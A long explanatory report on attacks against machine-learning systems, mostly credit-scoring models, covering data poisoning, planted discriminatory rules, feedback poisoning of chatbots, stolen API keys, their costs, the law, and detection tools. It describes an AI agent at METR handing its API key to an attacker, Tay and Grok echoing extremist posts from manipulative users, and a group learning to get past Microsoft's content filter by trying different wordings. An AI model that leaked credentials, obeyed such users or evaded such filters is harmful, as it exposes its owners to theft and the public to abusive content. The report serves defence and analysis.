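| Naive Bayes | +0.45, −41.0 | +0.83, −40.5 | +0.78, −41.9 |
| Logistic regression | +0.83, −23.5 | +0.83, −24.4 | +0.77, −28.1 |
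| Decision tree | +0.77, −21.5 | +0.73, −20.5 | +0.78, −30.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | +0.32, −18.5 | +0.75, −24.9 | +0.16, −4.4 |

The gap reached its maximum of 1 in four of the twelve cases. These results don't match the abstract, which describes a small fraction of poisoned data and preserved performance. Half of the combined data was poisoned, and an owner would surely investigate a loss of 20 or more points of accuracy. The extreme model in the proof would be even easier to notice, because predicting from gender alone on the COMPAS data would be right only about 51% of the time.

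The new attack also doesn't always have a better trade-off between discrimination and accuracy than the old one. Against logistic regression on COMPAS, random anchoring widened the gap by 0.67 and lowered accuracy by 13 points, while the new attack widened it by 0.77 and lowered accuracy by 28 points. The new attack had a clearer advantage against decision trees, where random anchoring changed the gap by between −0.04 and +0.21. Chan and Tong did not test models trained for fairness, or an attacker whose surrogate is a different kind of model from the target.

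All three studies let the model use the protected trait as an input. American lenders generally can't use race or sex to score applicants, so an attacker would have to rely on related features, such as the postal district in the example, and the effect would probably be weaker.

### When users train the model

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released on Twitter a chatbot called Tay that imitated a teenage girl. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data and material by comedians, and meant it to keep learning from its conversations. A few hours later, a post on the message board 4chan urged people to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay soon posted such language itself. Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 95,000 tweets.

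Users got many of the offensive tweets by telling Tay to repeat what they wrote, which would have worked even on a model that never learned from them. Other replies came without such a command. When somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this as language Tay had picked up from the trolls. That is plausible, but such phrases could also have been in the original training data, and one reply isn't enough to tell which.

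In its first statement, Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort to abuse the "commenting skills" of its chatbot Tay, as quoted in Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Two days after Tay's launch, the company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

Many chatbots collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and some companies train later versions on these ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) shows how an ordinary user could exploit this. The user can't write the model's answers, so they ask it to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, then reward the false one. The coin flip makes the model give the false statement only some of the time, which is necessary because the user can't reward a statement that never appears, and rewarding one the model already gives every time would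 teach it little.

The experiments used two models with 7 billion parameters each. The main test used 2,000 training examples, of which 10% were poisoned. When the researchers inserted the poisoned examples directly, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions, and its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. That 97% is an upper limit for someone with inside access. Hillel and colleagues report that prompts and ratings alone could also plant false facts, fake financial news and insecure coding habits.

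They did not try to make a model prejudiced. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that poisoned feedback could lead a reward model, which scores answers during training, to favour particular demographic groups, but it reports no experiment showing this. The number of ratings needed is also uncertain. Two hundred bad examples are few, but 10% of a popular service's ratings would be a huge number. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which attacks on human-feedback training needed at least 5% of the data, which the researchers thought might be impractical.

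### A hidden rule in the scoring code

An insider who can edit the scoring code can make the model discriminate without a poisoning attack. Hall's O'Reilly post describes a hypothetical case in which someone adds a rule that prevents a certain group from getting good outcomes. On the lender's server, a single line after the formula could subtract 2 from the logit if the applicant's postal district is on a list. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt ratio of 0.25 has a logit of 0.65 and should get the loan. If that applicant lives in a listed district, the extra line lowers the logit to −1.35, a probability of about 0.21, and the server declines the application.

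The application form has no field for ethnicity, so the rule needs a stand-in, such as district or first name, which will miss some members of the group and affect some people outside it. But the rule takes effect as soon as the new code goes live, without any retraining. Testing only the stored formula won't reveal it, but comparing versions of the code can, which is why Hall recommended version control.

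Hall also suggested that an attacker could hide a backdoor in just one model of a large ensemble. How well this works depends on how the ensemble combines its models. In a random forest that averages 500 trees, one altered tree can move the estimated probability by at most 0.002. A boosted model adds the outputs of its trees, so one tree could subtract the full 2 from the logit. Hall gives no example of anyone doing either.

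### How much data could an attacker really control?

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI. Of these, 71.6% said third parties couldn't access their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. The study also compared common research assumptions with practice. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered even more. Fewer than 11% of respondents drew between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. About 30% used no public data, and up to another 30% used public sources for more than 30% of their data.

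These shares overestimate what an outsider could alter, since nobody controls all the public data a company uses. Only 4.8% of respondents' companies were in finance or insurance, so the figures may not describe lenders well. Almost half of the respondents adapted models from third parties, which gives an attacker a chance to tamper with the model before the company receives it.

For models trained on web data, the share of training data that must be poisoned may be the wrong measure of how difficult an attack is. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. It also cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a 400-million-image dataset, or about 40,000 images, would cost $60. However, planting a backdoor that responds to a trigger is a narrower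 goal than changing how a model treats a whole group, and may require far less data.

An insider at a lender may be able to edit any record, so the practical limit is how many changes colleagues would overlook. An ε of 0.1 means 80 false records in the German credit data, which has 800 records, and almost 40,000 in the Lending Club data, which has about 396,000 loans. Colleagues would be much more likely to miss seven changed labels, but seven are enough only if the model has a small leaf close to the threshold.

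## What have such attacks cost?

In the example with seven changed labels, the lender's retrained decision tree declined 140 applicants whom it would otherwise have approved. The lender's accounts might show no loss. If 56% of those applicants would have repaid, the lender would give up the interest on about 78 loans but avoid about 62 defaults. The harm falls on the applicants, who can't know that someone tampered with the data.

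Partly for this reason, there is no verified public figure for the losses from a poisoned credit model, a backdoor in scoring code or a loan applicant who copied a lender's formula. There are figures for fraud against identity checks, bills run up with stolen access to language models, and settlements over systems that discriminated without being attacked. Adding them up would be a mistake, because a criminal's takings, a disputed bill and a payment to a state are different things.

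### Fraud against face checks

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes one of the clearest cases with a known dollar loss. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits in California and withdrew at least $3.4 million. The state used ID.me, a company that verifies identities by comparing a selfie with the photo on an identity document. The man forged driving licences that combined other people's details with photos of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. In 2023 a federal court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

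The face-matching model may have worked correctly, since it compared two pictures of the same man and found that they matched. The error was accepting the forged licences, and a more robust face matcher would not have prevented that.

Prosecutors in Shanghai described a case in 2021 that comes closer to an attack on a model. Two people bought photographs and personal data, animated the faces, and used a phone altered to bypass its camera to feed the video into a tax service's face check. They then issued false invoices with a face value of about 500 million yuan, or $76 million. MITRE's summary gives a similar sum as the amount the pair collected, which is doubtful because people who buy false invoices to reduce their taxes normally pay only a fraction of the face value. The pair's income and the lost tax were probably both much smaller than $76 million, and neither has a verified figure.

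The engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about $25 million) in 2024 after an employee joined a video call with faked colleagues. Lists of AI fraud often include this case, but the fakes deceived a person, not a deployed model, so it doesn't show how much money victims lose when models are attacked.

Banks can't easily produce better estimates. They can count defaults and fraudulent payments, but they can't tell from a payment that got through whether the fraudster had studied the detector. In the card fraud simulation by Lunghi and colleagues, one detector missed 18% of ordinary frauds. A bank with that detector couldn't easily separate losses from an attack from those it would have suffered anyway.

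### Bills for stolen access

Someone who steals the key to a language model's endpoint can cause a loss just by using the model, because providers charge for use and bill the key's owner. Security companies call this LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

The largest recent figures come from Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on November 2. Google's security business, Mandiant, had responded to incidents in financial services, retail, technology and transport during the year. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the finding that fraudulent charges in individual incidents exceeded $100,000 in a day. At some organisations, the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the attackers' access.

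Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that in one case from the same investigation, the intruders made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. In several others, the victim had never activated any language model services. The intruders got into its cloud account and switched them on, so a company can receive a large bill for a technology it doesn't use.

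Many thieves resell the access through a gateway that forwards each customer's request using one of a pool of stolen keys. One such service charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs. At that price, the service would need to sell nearly 16,700 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million, so the victim's bill is a poor measure of what the thief earned.

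Sugue describes an attacker who repeatedly created and deleted accounts while checking the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the victim owed. A company that relies on its monthly invoice to detect misuse will usually discover it too late.

Google sells both cloud services and security advice, so it has a commercial interest in this subject. Its headline numbers describe severe cases rather than typical ones, and they are charges, which a provider may later reduce or cancel. They are still better evidence than a survey estimate because Mandiant's investigators worked on the incidents.

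Smaller victims can find the bill harder to pay. Three developers in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that they were billed $82,314.44, about 457 times as much, after someone obtained their Google key on February 11 or 12, 2026. Google had not adjusted the bill by early March. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes the theft only as alleged and notes that the account comes from a Reddit post by one of the developers.

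### How METR lost $600,000 in credits

The best first-hand account of such a theft comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. The researcher had used AI to write the application, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login, so anyone on the internet could reach the agents for several days.

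An attacker found the server, probably by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested language models. The attacker asked an agent for its API key, and the agent revealed it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits.

METR did not pay that sum, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* therefore describes the amount as commercial value, not a direct financial loss. The developer's loss is uncertain. The stolen credits used its computing capacity, but running a model normally costs less than the price charged, and few people who use stolen access would have paid full price.

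The free credits also helped the theft go unnoticed, because METR had no bill to watch and could not set a spending limit on the key. Staff were used to large amounts of model output and many odd error messages, since METR's evaluations normally involve both. Not everyone could see on the internal dashboard which requests the provider had refused for exceeding its rate limit.

In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to advanced models, probed METR's public systems for weak points. One of those systems had a bug that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data. An independent researcher found the bug and received a reward, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. METR responded to the two incidents by hiring a head of security and extending its monitoring, among other measures. It has not published what these measures cost. For many organisations,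 such spending may be the largest cost of an incident.

Attackers can also collect keys in bulk by tampering with software that many companies use. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call models from different providers in the same way. In March 2026, malicious code in a component it depends on exposed keys and other credentials. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports 434,000 affected software pipelines, but the figure comes from an AI-generated summary that the OECD does not present as its official view. No verified total exists for the resulting losses, and an exposed key costs its owner nothing if it is replaced before anybody uses it.

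### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Attackers can also use stolen access to produce output that the provider forbids. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images with the Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. That December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people and obtained a court order to seize a website they used. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), published on February 27, named four developers of the network's tools, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139.

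Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the scheme allegedly worked. A user typed a description of an image into a program called de3u. A second program added a stolen key, forwarded the request to Microsoft's endpoint and sent back the image. De3u tried to stop Microsoft's service from rewriting the description to make it safer, and showed the user when the content filter had rejected it. The group could learn how to get past the filter by trying different wordings and seeing which ones failed. This is a black-box evasion attack carried out through another company's account.

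Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. It also alleges that the keys came from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, though it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys. Three of the users Microsoft sued had apparently made nothing that broke its rules.

The case is well documented but provides almost no information about cost. Microsoft claimed a loss of at least $5,000 within a year because the federal computer fraud law requires that much. It said its real costs were well above this and left the damages "to be proven at trial". An email to its lawyers suggested the group might have stolen millions, but Microsoft says several of the emails its lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame each other. The complaint does not estimate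 the harm to the people in the images.

The images also carried an embedded label that named Microsoft's service as their source and contained its trademark. The group's software could replace the label, but any image that kept it would have linked Microsoft to the content. Microsoft included a trademark claim in the lawsuit.

### What the NCSC reported in November 2026

Stolen access also makes it cheaper to attack other organisations. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The attackers use programs in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. Security teams built these programs to test their own defences. The agency said attackers combine these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven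 attacks*).

The NCSC had seen no new weaknesses, but it warned that attackers can now find a forgotten key or an unprotected API in minutes, where previously it might have gone unnoticed for years. The agents are noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* advises organisations on protecting themselves, and the agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

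The warning covers intrusions in general and is not evidence that criminals have started using AI agents to trick credit models or poison their data. But the easier such intrusions become, the less a lender can assume that only its own staff could change the scoring code.

### What discrimination has cost without an attacker

No regulator or court has publicly put a monetary value on discrimination that an attacker caused. The closest available figures are what companies have paid when their own systems allegedly discriminated.

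| Company | Settlement | Amount | Alleged cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnest, a student lender | Massachusetts attorney general, July 2025 | $2.5 million | Credit models and rules that disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants |
| SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants | Class action in a Massachusetts federal court, November 2024 | About $2.3 million | Scores that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters who used housing vouchers |
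| iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company | US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 2023 | $365,000 | Software that rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over |

The Earnest case is the most relevant to the lender in the running example. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average loan default rate among former students of an applicant's college, which made it harder for Black and Hispanic applicants to get good terms. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest automatically refused applicants without at least a green card and had not tested its models for unequal effects. The settlement required Earnest to start such testing. No court ruled on the allegations.

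The iTutorGroup case looks most like sabotage. The software needed only a rule, not a trained model, to reject people by age, and a malicious employee might add a similar rule to a lender's scoring code. One applicant discovered the age bias by applying twice, changing only the date of birth. The application with the real date failed, and the one with a later date led to an interview.

That settlement covered more than 200 applicants, or at most about $1,800 each. At the same rate, the 60 people in an earlier example who lost loans because of a planted rule would receive about $110,000 in total. This is only a rough indication of scale, because settlements depend on the size of the company, the strength of the evidence and how long the problem lasted. The sums above also leave out the companies' legal fees and the cost of rebuilding their systems.

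An attack could cost more or less than these cases. A lender that discovers a planted rule within a week will have harmed few people. If the rule stays in place for years, a jury may be angrier about deliberate cruelty than it would be about a badly chosen variable. These cases are most useful as a proxy when the lender failed to test, because a regulator could make the same complaint no matter who caused the unequal results.

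### Reputation

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. Four days later, xAI apologised and blamed a change to Grok's instructions that had been active for 16 hours and had made it echo extremist posts by users. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. Users exploited a weakness that xAI had created, much as users had exploited one in Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

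The commercial consequences were mixed. Within a week, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and similar contracts with three competitors. Wired reported that another federal agency had dropped a planned partnership because of the incident, but it signed an agreement with xAI in September. xAI was privately owned, so there was no public share price from which to judge investors' reactions. Nobody has published a verified figure for what the incident cost.

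Share prices are also imperfect evidence of cost. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8, 2023, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope. People often cite this figure as the cost of one wrong answer, but Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and investors may have reacted to the competition as much as to the error. There was also no attacker, and a one-day fall in market value is not money the company spent.

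Surveys of breach costs are meant to include the cost of losing customers. IBM, which sells security products, sponsors the best-known survey, and the Ponemon Institute conducts it. The 2025 edition covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach and put the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million. Of these organisations, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI.

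The $4.44 million figure is an average for data breaches of every kind, so it does not measure the cost of an attack on a model. The AI figures come from only about 78 organisations. The 97% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many organisations that had no AI breach lacked the same controls. The survey also concerns stolen or exposed data, whereas an applicant who lies to a credit model may expose no data.

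### What the EU and US require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act contains the most explicit legal duty to resist the attacks described so far. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those who develop the systems or put their name on them, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The systems must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Systems that keep learning after release also need protection against biased outputs that feed back into later decisions.

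The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks. A provider whose model fails under one of the credit attacks researchers tested has not automatically broken the law, because the measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks. Technical standards are supposed to define what that means in practice. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

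High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The Act excludes financial fraud detection from its credit category, and it also excludes biometric checks whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Article 15 would therefore usually not cover a bank's card fraud detector or a face check like ID.me's, even though attackers have a financial reason to fool both.

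The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then supported December 2, 2027, as the new date for systems used in areas such as credit scoring and recruitment. On that timetable, a lender can't have breached Article 15 yet.

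US law has no general equivalent. A lender there is more likely to face a claim about the results of its model. Under disparate impact, a policy can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even unintentionally. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims.

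A federal case against a lender based only on unequal results is therefore unlikely, but other legal routes remain. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims. States also have their own laws, and Massachusetts announced the Earnest settlement less than three months after the executive order.

### Does an attacker's involvement excuse the operator?

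No published court decision appears to settle whether a lender is liable for discrimination that an attacker planted in its model. The answer probably depends on whether the claimant has to prove intent. If so, the lender has a good defence, because the attacker's intent was not its own. The defence is weaker if the attacker was an employee, since employers are often liable for what their staff do at work, though a court might treat deliberate sabotage as outside the job.

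Under disparate impact, the attack could hurt the lender's position. A lender normally defends an unequal result by showing that the policy serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting repayment. It could argue this about the debt ratio, but a planted rule that rejects people from certain districts serves no such need. The federal retreat from disparate impact therefore makes an attack a better excuse than it was before 2025.

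A case from security law is a closer precedent. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the breaches led to more than $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Although Wyndham was a victim, a federal appeals court in 2015 allowed the commission to sue it for inadequate security. The company settled without paying a fine. A regulator could use the same reasoning against a lender that let dozens of contractors edit its training data without checks.

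The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If a hacker or other third party exploits a weakness in a defective product and contributes to the damage, that does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. However, the directive covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, so someone who loses only a loan or a job offer would need another law.

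Chatbot operators can less easily blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 because its chatbot had given wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. That customer had asked an honest question. Someone who tricked the chatbot into promising a refund would have a much weaker claim, because they would struggle to show they had relied on the promise in good faith.

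When keys are stolen, who pays for their use depends mostly on the customer's contract with the provider. The customer agreement that Microsoft quotes in its complaint makes customers responsible for controlling access and for any use that breaks the agreement. Microsoft cited the clause to describe its rules and sued the alleged thieves, not the customers whose keys they had used. The lawsuit did not raise the question of whether the clause would make a customer pay for a thief's requests.

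## Can explanation tools find and close weaknesses?

A lender that may have to cover the cost of an attack on its model has good reason to look for weaknesses before an attacker does. Hall's O'Reilly post proposed doing this with tools that many model builders already use to explain and debug models. Some only help the lender find a weakness. Others are meant to block an attack or alert the lender during one, and the evidence for them is uneven.

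| Tool | What the lender puts in | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | A model, an applicant and a reference applicant | Each feature's share of the difference in score |
| Sensitivity analysis | A model and an application to alter | The changes that move the score most |
| Owner-built surrogate | Many inputs and the model's outputs | A simple copy, showing what an outsider could learn |
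| Benchmark model | Each new application | A second score to compare with the first |
| Attribution-based detector | The Shapley values of each new application | A warning if the pattern looks unusual |
| Monotonic constraints | A permitted direction for each feature | A model that follows those directions |

### Shapley values for the declined applicant

The declined applicant's logit is 0.55 below that of the reference applicant described earlier, who has an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 0.30. Suppose those figures are the lender's averages. To split the gap between the two features, start with the average applicant and put in the declined applicant's real values one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment its real value goes in. For n features:

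φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the score when the features in S have their real values and the rest have their average values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

| Order | Change when income goes in | Change when the debt ratio goes in |
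|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.10 to −0.30, or −0.40 | −0.30 to −0.45, or −0.15 |
| Debt ratio first | −0.05 to −0.45, or −0.40 | 0.10 to −0.05, or −0.15 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −0.40 | −0.15 |

Adding both values to the baseline gives 0.10 − 0.40 − 0.15 = −0.45, the applicant's actual score. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) defines feature attributions as values that add up in this way.

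The order makes no difference here because the formula adds its two terms. It matters slightly for the probability of repayment. Income lowers that probability by 9.94 percentage points if it goes in first and 9.81 if it goes in second, and the Shapley value is the average, 9.88. The gap can be much larger in models whose features interact strongly. A model with 20 features has about a million sets of features to evaluate, so software uses faster methods. Tree SHAP, for example, uses the structure of decision trees to compute the values quickly.

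### When one feature dominates

To see which features most influence the model overall, the lender averages each feature's absolute Shapley values over many applicants. If stated income has by far the highest average and nobody checks it against a payslip, an attacker will probably target it first, so the lender should start by addressing that weakness.

The ranking doesn't show which features an applicant can falsify. Past defaults may dominate a model, but an applicant can't edit a credit bureau's files. Shapley values also describe how an applicant differs from the average, not what they would gain by lying. An applicant who earns the average of 50 thousand has a Shapley value of zero for income, but each extra thousand they claim still adds 0.04 to the logit.

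Hall (2019) worked through a realistic case in a code notebook, using an XGBoost model with monotonic constraints and 2005 data on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Shapley values showed that the customer's most recent repayment status strongly influenced the predicted probability of default. Hall then set that status to the same value for every test customer and averaged the predictions, a method called partial dependence. The average was 26% at one month late and 56% at two months late, and hardly changed after that.

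Hall also tried leaving the repayment status blank. One customer who was two months late had a predicted default probability of 59.5%. With the field blank, it fell to 15.1%, lower than the 16.3% predicted if the same customer had paid on time. The training data contained no blanks, so the model had never learned how to handle them. Customers probably can't delete this field themselves, since the card company records repayments, but an intruder or a faulty data feed could. The lender can close the gap by having a person review every application where the field is blank.

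### Sensitivity analysis

Hall found the blank-field problem through sensitivity analysis, changing inputs systematically and watching the output. Hall also tried ten values for each of four features for the same customer, or 10,000 combinations. The predicted default probability ranged from 2.7% to 60.9%.

The best-scoring versions are implausible as fraud because ordinary range and consistency checks would reject them. They include a monthly payment of over 500,000 Taiwan dollars from a customer with a credit limit of 40,000, and a repayment code of −2.2, which doesn't exist. A lender gets more useful results by restricting the search to changes that an applicant could make and support with documents.

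Hall also scored a million random customers and concluded that somebody could now force the model to give almost any prediction. But the test covered only a narrow range of customers, because Hall's code restarts the random number generator for every feature. Apart from the blanks Hall inserted in half of the tests, each customer's values are equally high or low for every feature.

A search like this can find a weakness but can't show that none remains. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) presents an exact search for models built from many trees. It represents the model as a set of yes-or-no choices, such as whether an input reaches a particular leaf, and requires the choices to be consistent. A standard optimisation program then finds the smallest change to an input that flips the model's decision, so the owner knows that no smaller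 change would flip it.

"Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers" reports that both boosted trees and random forests were extremely easy to evade on a digit recognition task. Adding adversarial training to each round of boosting made the boosted model harder to evade without reducing its accuracy, though the paper demonstrated this protection only on images of digits. Hall suggested recording the inputs that succeed in an attack and watching for them after launch, but an attacker could avoid detection by changing the values slightly.

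### What an outsider could learn

A model's owner can test what model extraction would reveal by building a surrogate. A lender, for example, can train a simple model, such as a small decision tree, on its own model's answers, then check how closely the two agree and what rules it can read from the copy. If one branch of the tree approves applicants with income above 52 and a debt ratio below 0.35, an outsider with the same answers could learn that rule too.

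In a notebook for a university course, Hall (2020) took the role of an outside attacker copying a monotonic model. Hall guessed what the credit card data might look like, made up 10,000 customers and trained a decision tree on the scores the model gave them. The stolen tree resembled the surrogate that Hall had built earlier in the course as the model's owner. This supports using an owner's surrogate to predict what an attacker could extract, but Hall gives no figure for how well either tree agreed with the original model.

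The lender will learn more if it also works under the attacker's constraints. It could train surrogates on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of the real model's answers and measure how often each agrees with the real model near the approval threshold. If 1,000 answers are enough to make a good copy, a limit of 5,000 queries a day won't stop an attacker from making one.

A poor copy is weak evidence of safety, because the attacker may choose queries better or use a more suitable kind of model.

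### A second opinion from a simple model

Hall's O'Reilly post also proposed scoring every application twice, once with the production model and once with a simple model the lender trusts. If the scores differ too much, the lender uses the simple model's answer or asks a person to decide.

Comparing each output with that of a clean copy of the formula, kept on a separate machine, would expose the hidden rule described earlier on the first application it affected. That rule lowered one applicant's repayment probability from 0.66 to 0.21 because of where they lived.

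Comparing the production model's score with a benchmark's does not catch an applicant who lies. If the declined applicant falsely claims an income of 52, both models approve, because both use the false figure as input. The comparison may also miss subtle poisoning. The seven changed labels in the earlier example moved a leaf's estimate only from 0.56 to 0.49, which is enough to reverse 140 decisions but too little to trigger an alarm set at a difference of 0.20. Djilani and colleagues found with credit data that attacks designed for one model often work on another, so the two scores may agree and both be wrong.

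Using a simple model as the benchmark also involves a trade-off. A lender uses a complicated model because it is more often right when the two disagree. For each disagreement, the lender must either have staff review it or fall back on the simple model and lose some accuracy. Hall gave no measurements of how many attacks the comparison would catch or how many honest applications it would delay, so for now the advice is only plausible. The comparison also depends on keeping the benchmark's code and training data out of the attacker's reach.

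### Spotting attacks from unusual attributions

An attack that changes thousands of pixels by tiny amounts can leave an image looking normal while the attributions for the model's answer look strange. To detect such attacks, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, calculated Shapley values for the internal layers of image classifiers and trained a second neural network to tell normal patterns from attacked ones. They reported high accuracy, including on kinds of attack not used in training.

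*Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) obtained similar results with simple off-the-shelf classifiers on 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked photographs. The attacks fooled the original model at least 98% of the time. However, the classifiers' training data included attacked images of the kind they were meant to catch, and a lender rarely has labelled examples of the frauds it will face.

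A detector can avoid that requirement by learning only from normal data. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) does this for tables of network traffic. It trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs, on the Shapley values of clean traffic. The Shapley values of attacked traffic should then be harder to rebuild.

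*Extending XReason* (2025) tests a detector based on formal explanations. A formal explanation is a small set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. The researchers altered 8,853 network traffic records, and 2,821 of them fooled the model. The detector flagged 1,731 of those (61%) and missed 1,090.

A 61% detection rate could be useful to a lender, depending on how many false alarms come with it. If 50 of 10,000 loan applications are manipulated, and a detector flags 61% of those and 5% of the honest ones, it produces about 31 correct alarms and 498 false ones, so only one alarm in 17 is correct.

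### When the attacker knows about the detector

These results come from attacks designed to fool only the model. Someone who knows that a detector is running can add it to the problem:

minimise cost(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≥ threshold, alarm(x′) ≤ limit and x′ feasible

The extra condition reduces the number of inputs that succeed, but often not by enough to stop the attack. *GraphRectify* (2026), which reviews attribution-based and other detectors, notes that attacks adapted to a detector can often bypass it, even if it had looked reliable before.

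*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, rather than unusual attributions, against an attacker who knows both the classifier and the detector. At a setting that falsely flags 5% of clean images, the detector's robust accuracy on its own was 21% to 23%. These figures don't cover detectors based on Shapley values, but there is reason to expect that those are vulnerable too. Baniecki and Biecek review attacks that change an explanation while leaving the prediction almost the same, and *The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes one that drives a protected feature's Shapley value to nearly zero. An attacker with such a method might be able to make a manipulated input's attributions look ordinary.

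The detector would add no information for the lender's formula. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its difference from the average, so the attributions contain the same information as the application form. An applicant who falsely claims an income of 52 has Shapley values of +0.08 and −0.15, the same as an honest applicant with that income and debt ratio.

Attributions may be more useful for watching trends. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) cites research in which attributions shifted before accuracy dropped noticeably. Lenders learn about accuracy slowly, because defaults take months to appear. If income's average contribution rose by 0.10 in a week, applicants would be claiming 2,500 more on average, and the lender could check a sample of payslips. A pay rise at a large local employer could also cause this increase.

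### Manipulations that monotonic constraints rule out

A monotonic constraint is a rule imposed in training that the score may only rise, or only fall, as a given feature increases. For income, it guarantees that

score(higher income, everything else equal) ≥ score(lower income, everything else equal)

In boosted trees, the training program enforces monotonicity as it builds each tree. If a higher income must never worsen the score, the program discards any split that would give the higher-income side a worse score, and limits later splits to preserve that order. Because every tree follows the rule, their sum does too. Proving monotonicity is harder for an already trained neural network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking an arbitrary network for monotonicity is as computationally hard as certifying its robustness.

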